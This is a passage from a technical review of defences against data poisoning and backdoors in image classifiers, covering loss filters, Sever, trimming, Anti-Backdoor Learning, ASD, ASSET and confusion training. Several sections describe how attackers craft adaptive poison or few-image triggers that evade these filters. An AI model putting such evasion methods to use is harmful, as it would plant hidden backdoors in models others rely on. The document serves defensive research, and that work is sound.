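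Steinhardt and colleagues defended two-class classifiers by limiting how far an example could be from the centre of its class, both in a straight line and along the line joining the two class centres. If the defender knew the true centres, the test error could not exceed 7% for telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, or 10% for telling dogs from fish, even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The most damaging attack they tried produced an error of 4%.

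A real defender has to estimate the centres, and poison can shift them just as it shifts the weights in the ten-point example. When Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the centres from the poisoned data, the error on the digits rose to 40% with the same amount of poison. With 5% poison or less, they could still show the digits and the dog and fish pictures were safe. Estimating the centres from trusted examples would avoid the problem. The later defence BaDLoss uses trusted examples as its reference for loss.

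Distance limits were much weaker on text. On film reviews from the website IMDB, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the defender knew the true centres. Each review had 89,527 inputs, one for each word in the vocabulary, and most of these words have little to do with whether the review is favourable. Steinhardt and colleagues think that these irrelevant inputs give an attacker a lot of freedom to craft poison within the limits.

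### Poison chosen with the filter in mind

Koh and colleagues tested the loss filter and four other filters against poison designed to evade them. With 3% poison, a spam classifier's error on the Enron emails rose from 3% to 24% despite the filters. Older attacks, which ignored filters, failed against the same defences. The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, so the results show what is possible in a bad case. Koh and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot rely on discarding high-loss examples, because poison need not have a high loss under a model trained on it.

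Diakonikolas and colleagues also found that discarding the worst-fitted examples can fail, while testing their own defence, Sever. On artificial data with 500 input features, a classifier trained without poison had an error of 5.8%. With 1.5% poison and a filter that removed the examples with the highest loss, the error exceeded 30% under the attack that was most effective against that filter. In their tests on models that predict numbers, most of the simpler filters did worse than no filter, because they removed mainly clean examples and so gave the remaining poison more influence.

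Sever uses each example's pull on the weights. In the ten-point example, this pull is proportional to the input times the error. At w = 0.083, each clean point pulls w upwards with a strength of 0.92, and the poisoned point pulls it downwards with a strength of 8.26. Training stops when the pulls balance, so the one poisoned point pulls nine times as hard as each of the nine clean points, even though its loss is lower.

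In a model with many weights, several poisoned examples can together corrupt the model, even though the gradient of the loss on each one may look normal. Sever therefore finds the direction in which the examples' gradients vary most, discards the examples whose gradients deviate most along it, and retrains. On the Enron emails with 1% of the data poisoned, Sever's error was at most 7.3% under any attack tested, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences.

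Sever often needed more than one round of filtering. With 3% poison, two rounds left an error of up to 13.5%, because the model classified some poisoned emails correctly until the filter had removed others. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less. This is another form of masking, in which some poisoned examples make others look normal.

### Trimming in neural networks

Shen and Sanghavi also tried trimming on neural networks. In one test on CIFAR-10, they gave 40% of the images wrong labels, always using the same wrong label for each class. Ordinary training reached 62% accuracy, trimming reached 81%, and training on only the correctly labelled images reached 90%. They discarded slightly more data than was mislabelled, to imitate a defender who does not know the exact share. Discarding too much can do more harm than the wrong labels. On a small subset of MNIST with 10% wrong labels,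 accuracy was 90.6% after discarding a quarter of the data and 92.4% without trimming.

Trimming does not work well against clean-label poison. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 500 subtly altered images. When the network learned from scratch, only about 8% of these images made the attack succeed. Discarding the highest-loss examples during training removed mostly clean images and did not eliminate the harmful ones.

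For dirty-label backdoors, Shen and Sanghavi got much better results. They added a small mark to 250 CIFAR-10 images, about 0.5% of the training data, and labeled them as a target class. They then discarded the worst-fitted 2% of the data, or about 1,000 images, so at least 750 of the discarded images were clean. In four tests with different classes and marks, the attack success rate fell from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%. Clean accuracy fell by at most about half a percentage point.

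These results depended on measuring the loss early, before the network had learned the poisoned images. Shen and Sanghavi ran four rounds of trimming with early stopping, restarting from random weights each time, and trained fully only in the last round. Without early stopping, the defence performed poorly. Early stopping would not help against the fast-learned triggers that *Anti-Backdoor Learning* describes, because trimming would keep the poisoned images.

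## Anti-Backdoor Learning and examples that are learned too fast

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Yige Li and colleagues treated low loss as a sign that a training example is poisoned. Their defence, ABL, trains the model for a short period, sets aside the examples with the lowest loss, and later trains the model to get them wrong. It needs no trusted examples.

### How fast a network learns a trigger

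Anti-Backdoor Learning reports nine training runs of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the 50,000 training images poisoned by a different backdoor attack. In all nine runs, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. In six, the loss on the poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs. The three slower attacks were SIG, which overlays faint wavy stripes on the image, and FC and LBA, which design the poison around the features that a network computes internally.

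The researchers argue that attackers cannot easily keep poisoned images from being learned too fast, because a trigger that is hard to learn would work less often or require more poisoned images. In their tests at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss on BadNets images fell faster at higher rates.

### Why an early filter is not enough

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* gives several reasons why it does not work to delete the images with the lowest loss after, say, five epochs. The fast-falling curves are averages, and some poisoned images still have high losses at that point. Several attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so a filter that found 98% of the 5,000 in these runs would miss 100, which might be enough for the attack to succeed. Waiting longer does not help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have low losses too. A poisoned image also has a low loss only once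 the model has learned it, so the model already has the backdoor by the time the filter can recognise the poison.

In one test, a model was trained normally for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% BadNets poison. Only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned, compared with about 10% expected from a random choice. ABL therefore changes the training objective to widen the gap between poisoned and clean losses, and later makes the model unlearn what it learned from the poison.

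### Holding the clean images back

For the first 20 of 100 epochs, ABL replaces each example's loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

Here γ is a threshold, which Anti-Backdoor Learning sets at 0.5. The sign is +1 when ℓ is above γ and −1 when it is below. A loss of 0.5 means the model gives the example's label a probability of about 0.61.

For an example with a loss of 0.9, the sign is +1 and the objective is 0.9, so training lowers the loss as usual. For an example with a loss of 0.3, the sign is −1 and the objective is −0.3. Lowering the objective to −0.4 raises the loss to 0.4, so the model fits the example less well. Once the loss passes the threshold of 0.5, the sign flips back, so the loss of an ordinary example hovers around 0.5.

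The same rule applies to poisoned examples, so it is not obvious why they don't hover there too. The researchers say only that their losses fall too fast for the threshold to hold them. A possible reason is that an example's pull on the weights fades with the gap between 1 and the probability of its label:

| Loss | Probability of the label | Objective | Direction of the push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
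| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.9 | Lower the loss | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | −0.3 | Raise the loss | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 | Raise the loss | 0.01 |

When a clean image's loss falls gradually below the threshold of 0.5, training pushes it back up strongly. If a poisoned image's loss drops to 0.01 within a few training steps, it has already passed the range where this push is strong. At 0.01, the push is about 40 times weaker than just below the threshold.

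In the researchers' tests with the threshold γ set to 0.5, the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss were all poisoned, compared with 26% under normal training. On part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the share rose from 21% to 100%. A higher threshold further widened the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images but made training less stable.

### Unlearning from a small sample

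At epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10. It then trains normally for 60 epochs to recover accuracy. In the last 20 epochs it minimises

average loss on the other 49,500 images − average loss on the isolated 500

so that training lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second.

If 10% of the dataset is poisoned, at least 4,500 poisoned images remain in the first group, and training on them continues to reinforce the backdoor. But they make up only 9% of that group's average, while the second group can consist entirely of poisoned images. If it does, and the model fits both sets of poison equally well, unlearning weakens the backdoor about 11 times as strongly as training reinforces it. The 500 images also share a trigger and a target label with the other 4,500, so weakening the link for some of them weakens it for all.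 After deleting the 500 images and retraining from scratch, the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 3.04% after unlearning.

It is important that the isolated set contain only poisoned images, because each image in it has 99 times the weight of an ordinary one, and a clean image there pushes the model towards a mistake with all of that weight. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so the push continues after the backdoor has gone. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, tested ABL against nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and found an average clean accuracy of 89.4%, compared with 94.0% without a defence. They attribute the drop to excessive unlearning.

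### Results in the original tests

ABL lowered the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.73% to 7.69% at a poisoning rate of 10%. The best of three competing defences, all of which used some clean data, left it at 20.40%. Average clean accuracy was 84.76% with ABL and 83.55% without any defence, but this comparison slightly favours ABL because only the defended runs used randomly cropped and flipped images. Cropping and flipping were left out of the undefended runs because they interfere with backdoors.

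ABL did worst against the composite attack, which still succeeded 29.81% of the time, followed by Dynamic at 18.46% and Blend at 16.23%. Composite and Dynamic are the only two of the ten attacks whose trigger varies from image to image, which may weaken the common link that unlearning relies on. Blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture, and the researchers suspect that this pattern resembles artefacts found in clean images. On other data, ABL did worst against Blend, which succeeded 24.59% of the time on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and 21.42% of the time on the ImageNet subset.

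ABL always isolates 1% of the data, even when nothing is poisoned. On clean datasets this lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on GTSRB and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset. A defender with serious doubts about a dataset might well accept the lower accuracy.

Anti-Backdoor Learning also tests higher poisoning rates while still isolating only 1% of the data. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL reduced the success rates of four attacks to between 5% and 27%. At 70%, BadNets stayed at 5% and Trojan rose to 29%, but Blend reached 62% and Dynamic 69%. The unlearning formula makes some failures like these likely. With 70% poison, poisoned images make up 70% of the average over the images that were not isolated, so the push away from the backdoor is only about 1.4 times as strong as the pull towards it. The paper points out that nobody should train on such a dataset.

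### Re-tests by other groups

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, got very different results. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, tested one at a time, the average attack success rate was 81.34% with ABL and 79.20% without a defence. Across six attacks on GTSRB, ABL lowered it from 74.41% to 45.45%.

Most of their attacks poisoned 1% of the data, a tenth of the rate in the original tests, and one used only 25 images. A lower rate gives the model fewer chances to learn the trigger, which could easily explain the failure. But lowering the rate did not hurt ABL when its designers changed nothing else. Across the same six attacks, the average attack success rate after the defence was 4.7% with 1% of the data poisoned and 6.9% with 10%.

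Alex and colleagues also replaced the unlearning step, which they found unstable. They discarded the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 that is 7,500 images, more than enough to include all 500 poisoned ones. The attacks still worked, so the ranking must have left a fair number of poisoned images outside the lowest 15%. It could still have caught, say, 400 of the 500, because the remaining 100 could have been enough for some attacks. Unlearning can succeed with a small, pure sample of the poison, but deletion has to find nearly all of it, so the re-test required more of the loss ranking than ABL does. Still, the instability of unlearning is a practical problem for ABL.

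A low poisoning rate seems to matter for some attacks. Alex and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images blended with random noise were much harder to learn than ordinary images at a low poisoning rate, and became easier only when the rate was high enough. At 1%, this attack succeeded 99.90% of the time despite the defence. This led them to look for backdoors that models learn either unusually slowly or unusually fast.

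*Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack and reports a test of it against ABL with unlearning, at even lower poisoning rates. With 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 98.47% of the time after the defence, and with 250 it succeeded every time. In the test with 25, only three of the 500 images ABL isolated came from the target class, so it had found at most three poisoned images. The poisoned images had losses about as high as those of clean images. Unlearning the other 497 isolated images only damaged the model, lowering clean accuracy from 89.5% to 83.3%. In the test with 250, clean accuracy fell from 89.4% to 75.3%.

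The poisoning rate cannot explain the differences within the GTSRB results. Nearly all the improvement there was against two attacks. ABL cut the success rate of a small corner patch from 90.37% to 1.97%, and that of a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies from 99.67% to 8.62%. On CIFAR-10, the same frequency attack, also at a 1% poisoning rate, still succeeded 98.68% of the time with ABL.

ABL is also sensitive to its settings. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested it against six attacks, mostly at a poisoning rate of 5%, and tried six values of γ for each. With the best value for each attack, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.1%. With γ at 0.5, the value in the original paper, five of the six attacks succeeded about 100% of the time. The best value was zero for four of the six attacks. At zero, the sign never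 changes, so ABL's first stage is ordinary training, which had isolated poisoned examples poorly in the original tests. A defender could not choose γ this way in practice, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Network | Poisoning rate | Treatment of flagged images | Success rate without ABL | Success rate with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
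| *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, ten attacks | WideResNet-16-1 | 10% | Unlearn | 97.7% | 7.7% |
| *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, six attacks | WideResNet-16-1 | 1% | Unlearn | 85.4% | 4.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, nine attacks | ResNet-18 | Mostly 5% | Unlearn | 98.9% | 2.7% |
| Gao and colleagues, best γ for each of six attacks | ResNet-18 | Mostly 5% | Unlearn | 99.4% | 2.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, γ = 0.5, six attacks | ResNet-18 | Mostly 5% | Unlearn | 99.4% | 85.4% |
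| Alex and colleagues, seven attacks | ResNet-50 | Mostly 1% | Discard 15% and retrain | 79.2% | 81.3% |

The attacks differ from row to row, so the table cannot isolate one cause, but it does show that ABL can work at 1% and fail at 5%. The lower poisoning rate probably accounts for the failures against random noise and the 25-image attack. For the rest of the gap, the switch from unlearning to deletion and the choice of network, threshold and training schedule look at least as important as the poisoning rate. Even with the best γ for each attack, Gao and colleagues found an average success rate of 50.3% on a set of face photographs with a different network.

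Chen and colleagues also measured how accurately ABL isolates poisoned images. On average, it flagged 90.64% of the poisoned images and 1.07% of the clean ones, so at a poisoning rate of 5%, about 82% of the flagged images would be poisoned. They attribute the errors to some poisoned images keeping a high loss and some classes naturally having lower losses than others. Their own defence uses ABL's lowest-loss 1% only as a starting sample. It finds the parts of the network that respond most strongly to that sample, then uses them to find the rest of the poisoned images. This method found 99.95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones.

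### Whether stronger attacks are easier to spot

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* claims more broadly that the stronger an attack is, the faster the loss on its poisoned examples falls, which makes it easier to detect. If this is true, an attacker would have to weaken a backdoor to make it harder to detect.

Whether this is true depends on what "strong" means. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) use the word for attacks with large triggers and high poisoning rates, and agree that models learn these before clean data. They found that models learned clean data first when the backdoor was weak, for instance because other training images gave the model conflicting evidence about what the trigger meant. The claim holds up well in this sense, but it is close to saying that easily learned triggers are learned early.

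Defenders care about an attack's success rate, and the evidence that stronger attacks are learned faster is much weaker when strength is measured that way. In the original tests, BadNets succeeded 100% of the time at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, yet its loss fell at a different speed at each rate. SIG and LBA were among the slow attacks, and both succeeded more than 99% of the time. Once an attack's success rate is near 100%, making its trigger even easier to learn makes the attack easier to detect without making it work better. An attacker can avoid this by stopping before the trigger is that easy to learn. The random-noise attack at a 1% poisoning rate and *Narcissus* with 25 images both succeeded almost every time without an unusually fast drop in loss.

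A fast drop in loss did not reliably predict success for ABL either. In the original tests, the three attacks whose loss fell most slowly were among those ABL handled best, with attack success rates below 0.1% after the defence. Blend and Dynamic, two of the three attacks it handled worst, were among the six whose loss was near zero after two epochs. The loss curves show averages, but ABL depends on which 500 images have the lowest losses and on how well unlearning them carries over to the others.

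The claim that poisoned examples are learned faster is harder to sustain against adaptive attackers. "Anti-Backdoor Learning" (ABL) left adaptive attacks for future work, noting that nobody had yet shown how to keep the loss on poisoned examples high without controlling the training. Gao and colleagues later tested triggers chosen to make the losses on poisoned and clean images fall by similar amounts. In three of four versions, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against ABL. The attacker in these tests could see the whole dataset and knew the type of network, but had no control over training.

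### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, use two ImageNet examples to show why no defence can tell a trigger from a natural feature without some further assumption. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures, so that each poisoned picture was a fairly plausible, correctly labelled photograph of a cat in a hat. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. In the second, the training data was unaltered, but adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". The ball would count as a trigger by most definitions of a backdoor. A detector that uses only the data and the model's behaviour therefore has no basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls.

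If a natural cue of this kind is easier to learn than the trigger, ABL will isolate the images that contain it, unlearn the natural cue and leave the backdoor in place. The argument applies only to defenders who know nothing else about the data, so it does not rule out detection. A defender who knows who supplied each image, or has trusted photographs in which cats rarely wear hats, has more evidence for telling a trigger from a natural cue.

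Khaddaj and colleagues base their own detector on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and measure strength by how much one more training example with a feature changes the model. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains k of them, where a higher output means that the model favours the label more clearly. The strength at k is then

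s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A working backdoor must have a high strength at some number of poisoned examples. Suppose the output on triggered images is −5 with no poisoned examples in training and +5 with 500. The output rises by 10 over 500 added examples, so at least one of them must raise it by 0.02 or more. If a natural feature had a higher strength than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have good reason to flag it first.

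This measure counts examples, whereas ABL's counts epochs, but it has a similar problem with very strong attacks. To estimate strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each of eight tests, each model on a random half of CIFAR-10. In seven tests, strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, with 5% poison, the AUROC was only 0.609. Each half contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the models learned the backdoor so thoroughly from these that adding one more had almost no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. When they used random subsets of 30%, with about 750 poisoned images each, the AUROC rose to 0.993.

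These AUROC figures test the assumption, because calculating them required the true list of poisoned images. The detector that worked without the list had AUROCs between 0.744 and 0.955, which was still good enough for a defence. After the researchers discarded the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one test) and retrained, the models classified triggered images correctly 83% to 85% of the time, almost as often as clean ones. The method requires training 100,000 models, which is too expensive for most defenders, whereas ABL requires only one.

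### Adaptive dataset splitting

ABL selects its suspected examples once, at epoch 20, and cannot correct a mistake afterwards. Gao and colleagues proposed a defence called ASD, which divides the data into two pools and revises the split throughout training. The clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class, and the model learns from their labels. The other pool starts with the whole suspect dataset, and the model learns from those images without using their labels.

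The model never sees the poisoned labels, so it does not learn the backdoor, and dirty-label poison keeps a high loss. ASD therefore moves the examples with the lowest loss into the clean pool, which is the opposite of ABL's rule. It does this class by class at first, so that easy classes don't fill the pool, and later across the whole dataset.

This leaves out difficult clean images, whose losses are as high as those of poisoned images. To tell the two apart, ASD trains a temporary copy of the model for one epoch on the whole labelled dataset and measures how far each example's loss falls. The copy learns the trigger quickly, so the loss falls much more on poisoned images than on difficult clean ones, and ASD adds the examples with the smallest drop to the clean pool. For example, if a poisoned image and a blurred photograph both start with a loss of 4, the epoch might reduce their losses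 to 0.5 and 3.5, and only the photograph would join the pool. Without this last stage, clean accuracy reached only about 80%.

With all its stages, ASD lowered the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 1.1%. Its clean accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 88.7% for ABL at its best settings, but training took about three times as long. The adaptive triggers that defeated ABL had success rates of at most 1.3% against ASD. Gao and colleagues think this is because the attacker prepared the triggers on an ordinary model, whose losses behaved differently from those of a model trained with ASD.

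Chen and colleagues found that ASD wrongly treated 47.7% of clean images as suspect, because it keeps half of the dataset in the second pool. This does less harm than it would under ABL, since the model still learns from these images without their labels. Errors among the trusted images are more dangerous. Gao and colleagues tested four attacks after replacing some of the 100 trusted images with poisoned ones. No attack succeeded more than 4.1% of the time with up to three images replaced, but two succeeded about 99% of the time or more once a fourth was replaced.

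## ASSET and confusion training, which create a difference in loss

ABL and ASD change how a model trains but still aim to produce a usable classifier. A defender can instead train a separate detection model and discard it after recording its losses. This model can be very bad at classifying images, as long as its losses on poisoned examples differ from its losses on clean ones.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue for this approach in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. Most earlier detectors train a model normally, let it learn the backdoor, and rely on the poisoned examples then standing out, but an attacker can choose poison that doesn't. Once the attacker has handed over the data, however, only the defender decides how to train on it. In principle, the best training procedure for detection cannot do worse than ordinary training, because ordinary training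 is one of the options, but finding a better one is difficult.

ASSET and confusion training both use trusted examples to control the loss on clean data. ASSET gives poisoned examples a higher loss than clean ones, while confusion training gives them a lower loss.

### ASSET's opposing objectives

In ASSET, Pan and colleagues train a detection model to lower its loss on the trusted examples while raising its loss on the suspect dataset. Training minimises

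average loss on the trusted examples − average loss on the suspect dataset

Most of the suspect dataset is clean and resembles the trusted examples. The model cannot easily lower its loss on a trusted picture of a dog while raising it on a similar suspect picture, so the two objectives roughly cancel out on clean pictures. Poisoned pictures have no counterpart among the trusted examples, so nothing offsets the increase in their loss.

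A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the average loss is C on clean examples, both trusted and suspect, and P on poisoned ones. If r is the poisoning rate, the objective becomes

C − [(1 − r)C + rP] = r(C − P)

If 5% of the data is poisoned and every example has a loss of 2, the objective is zero. It stays at zero if every loss rises to 10. If the clean loss C is 1 and the poison loss P is 6, the objective falls to 0.05 × (1 − 6) = −0.25, so minimising it creates a gap between the two losses.

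ASSET alternates between lowering the loss on a batch of trusted examples and raising it on a batch of suspect ones. The two steps can use different losses. For trusted examples, ASSET uses the variance of the scores that the model gives the classes before converting them into probabilities. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 have a variance of 2, while scores of 2, 2 and 2 have a variance of zero and give each class a probability of a third. Minimising the variance therefore makes the model give all classes similar probabilities on clean pictures, and it requires no labels.

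If the suspect data have labels, the second step raises the cross-entropy loss. With ten classes, if the model gives every class the same probability for a clean picture, the picture's label has a probability of 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. If the model gives a poisoned picture's label a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.91.

### The inner step for rare or slowly learned poison

The formula also shows why rare poison is a problem. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the same change in C and P lowers the objective by only 0.0025. A large network can lower it much further by memorising which pictures are trusted. If the loss falls to 1 on the trusted pictures and stays at 2 on all the suspect ones, the objective falls to −1 without separating poisoned pictures from clean ones. Slowly learned attacks cause a similar problem, because they require longer training, which gives the network more time to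 memorise.

ASSET therefore adds an inner step that selects the most suspicious examples in each suspect batch, and raises the loss only on those:

1. An ordinary model, already trained on the whole suspect dataset, computes its outputs for a trusted batch and a suspect batch.
2. A very small network learns from these outputs to give trusted examples a score of 0 and suspect examples a score of 1.
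3. ASSET selects the suspect examples whose scores are unusually close to 1.

Clean examples appear in both batches, so the small network gets conflicting training signals about them. With 5% poison and batches of equal size, the optimal score is about 0.49 for a clean example and 1 for a poisoned one. The cut-off adapts to the spread of scores in each batch, because some batches contain more poison than others. It is also strict, because missing some poison does less harm than selecting many clean examples.

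On CIFAR-10 with 5% BadNets poison, ASSET caught 39.0% of the poisoned images without the inner step and 99.5% with it. With 20% poison, it caught 96.6% even without the inner step.

### Setting the threshold

Once training ends, the defender has to decide how high a loss must be to count as suspicious, without knowing the poisoning rate. A common method fits two bell curves to the losses, one for clean examples and one for poisoned examples. If poison is rare, this method tends to split the clean examples into two groups and overlook the poison.

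ASSET first sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest losses. If at most half of the data is poisoned and the losses separate poisoned from clean examples well, this removes all the poison. ASSET then fits a bell curve to the remaining losses and flags every example in the full dataset whose loss has a probability density below 10⁻⁶ under that curve. If the curve has a mean of 2.30 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is about 2.85.

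### How confusion training works

Confusion training, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, makes clean data hard to fit. It has three main steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the suspect dataset, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Continue training on a mixture of suspect examples with their given labels and trusted examples with random wrong labels.
3. Flag the suspect examples whose labels the model still predicts.

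In the second step, the trusted examples count 19 times as much as the suspect ones:

(loss on suspect batch + 19 × loss on mislabelled trusted batch) / 20

Suppose there are ten classes, and the model cannot distinguish trusted pictures of dogs from clean suspect ones. Its best strategy is to give each label a probability equal to its weighted share, which is 1/20, or 5%, for "dog" and about 10.6% for each of the nine wrong labels. The model therefore stops predicting "dog", and its loss on a clean dog picture is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. If a suspect dog picture has a black square and the label "cat", the model can still use the square to predict "cat" with a probability near 1, for a loss near zero, because no trusted picture contains the square.

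The program draws new wrong labels at every step, because the model could memorise fixed ones. The trusted examples do not need true labels, because the ordinary model's predictions are accurate enough to show which label to avoid.

To strengthen the effect, Qi and colleagues run six rounds. After each of the first five, they rank the whole dataset by loss and train the next round on the lowest-loss examples, starting with half the dataset and ending with 1%. If 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned and the ranking keeps them all, the poisoning rate rises from 0.3% to 30% by the last round. This increase probably matters most when there are many classes. With 43 classes, each wrong label would have a share of only 2.3%, less than the right label's 5%, so the weighting alone would not stop the model from predicting correctly.

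The program then uses the model from the last round to check the whole original dataset. To reduce false positives, it flags examples only in classes where the model's internal features appear to form two distinct groups.

Like ABL, confusion training treats a low loss as suspicious, but it does not need the trigger to be easier to learn than ordinary features. The model only has to be able to use the trigger after it has stopped using ordinary features to predict the right labels.

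### Results in supervised learning

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training with 2,000 trusted images against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, most at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. It caught at least 96% of the poison in every case, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 3.5%. After they removed the flagged images and retrained, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time. In the same tests, five of the attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against ABL.

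Confusion training also worked on larger datasets. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images and 1% poison, it caught at least 99.5% of the poison in three attacks and flagged only 0.1% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues suggest that a large, complicated dataset is harder for the confused model to memorise. They then trained a much larger network on the filtered images, and none of the attacks succeeded. A defender can therefore filter data with a small model before training an expensive one. On a set of 600,000 program files for malware detection, the method caught at least 99.8% of the poison and flagged 3% of the clean files.

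Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 trusted images for each. The last three attacks in the table are clean-label.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poison caught by ASSET | Clean images flagged by ASSET | Poison caught by confusion training | Clean images flagged by confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 99.5% | 0.55% | 99.0% | 3.72% |
| Blended | 5% | 100% | 0% | 98.1% | 4.53% |
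| WaNet | 10% | 90.7% | 8.09% | 95.8% | 2.64% |
| ISSBA | 1% | 95.6% | 0.36% | 96.6% | 4.37% |
| Label-consistent | 1% | 96.2% | 0.75% | 100% | 9.01% |
| Sleeper Agent | 1% | 96.6% | 0.39% | 95.2% | 5.44% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 92.0% | 0.34% | 0% | 5.54% |

On attacks other than Narcissus, ASSET caught an average of 96.4% of the poison and confusion training caught 97.5%. ASSET usually flagged fewer clean images. Narcissus used only 25 poisoned images, of which ASSET caught 23 and confusion training caught none. After filtering and retraining, Narcissus succeeded 9.7% of the time with ASSET and 100% with confusion training.

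Pan and colleagues attribute this failure to the trigger's design. The trigger is closely tied to the ordinary features of the target class, so when confusion training teaches the model to stop associating those features with the label, the model can no longer fit the poisoned images either.

Confusion training also failed at very high poisoning rates. With half of the images poisoned, it missed all 25,000 poisoned images in both attacks tested, perhaps because its settings suit lower rates. In tests of the same two attacks at rates from 0.05% to 50%, ASSET never missed more than 17 poisoned images.

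### Data without labels and pre-trained models

In self-supervised learning, a model first learns from unlabelled data, for instance by filling in hidden parts of images. A developer then uses a small labelled dataset to adapt it to a task. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning only the unlabelled images. ASSET can check these images by using the variance of the scores in both of its steps, but confusion training cannot, because it needs a label to compare with the model's prediction.

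Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 with three attacks and four self-supervised learning methods. It caught between 91.3% and 98.2% of the poison and flagged less than 1% of the clean images. With one of these learning methods, they also tested five older detectors, adapted to work without labels, and the best caught an average of 25.7% of the poison. Two of the attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time even without a defence. The third succeeded 81.4% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with ASSET.

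In transfer learning, a developer takes a model trained by someone else and continues training it on new labelled data. Poisoned and clean examples are often harder to separate in this setting because the model already has well-developed features. Across four attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET caught at least 95.2% of the poison, while confusion training caught between 0% and 94.6%. In confusion training's best result, at a poisoning rate of 20%, the 5.4% of poisoned images it missed still let the attack succeed 93.2% of the time.

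Confusion training did much better on STL-10, another set of images in ten classes, where it caught an average of 94.0% of the poison and ASSET caught 96.8%. Its poor results on CIFAR-10 therefore do not show that it fails at transfer learning in general.

### Tests against adaptive attackers

Pan and colleagues also tested ASSET against attackers who altered their poison so that a trained detection model would classify it as clean. In the harder version, the attacker knew the defender's networks, the suspect dataset and the trusted examples. The share of poison caught fell from 99.5% to 60.6% for BadNets and from 92.0% to 36.0% for Narcissus.

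The alterations also weakened some of the triggers. Without any defence, Narcissus's success rate fell from 99.7% to 25.3%. After filtering and retraining, only BadNets still succeeded more than half of the time, at 58.3%. When the defender also used the flagged images for unlearning, as ABL does, no attack succeeded more than 3.2% of the time. But unlearning from wrongly flagged images lowered clean accuracy to 71.2% in the label-consistent test, where ASSET had flagged 37.3% of the clean images.

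When the attacker did not know which type of network the defender used, ASSET caught at least 83.4% of the poison. Pan and colleagues suggest keeping the network type secret. This would help only while attackers cannot guess the type, and developers often use one of a few standard networks.

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against triggers that would be hard to use once the model had stopped using ordinary features. In one test, the trigger moved each image to the next class in a list, so the model had to recognise the original class as well as the trigger. Confusion training caught 86.6% of this poison, and the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time after retraining. In another test, the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds no foreign pattern. The method caught 83.6% of this poison, and the attack succeeded 7.2% of the time after retraining. These results do not cover Narcissus,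 and Qi and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks may be possible.

### What the methods cost

Both methods need more computation than ABL. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Pan and colleagues, ABL took 14 minutes, ASSET an hour, and confusion training an hour and 45 minutes. Half of ASSET's time was spent training the ordinary model for its inner step. The defender must then train the final model on the filtered data. Confusion training is also sensitive to the choice of detection network. It worked reliably with two of the four networks that Qi and colleagues tried, but often failed with the other two.

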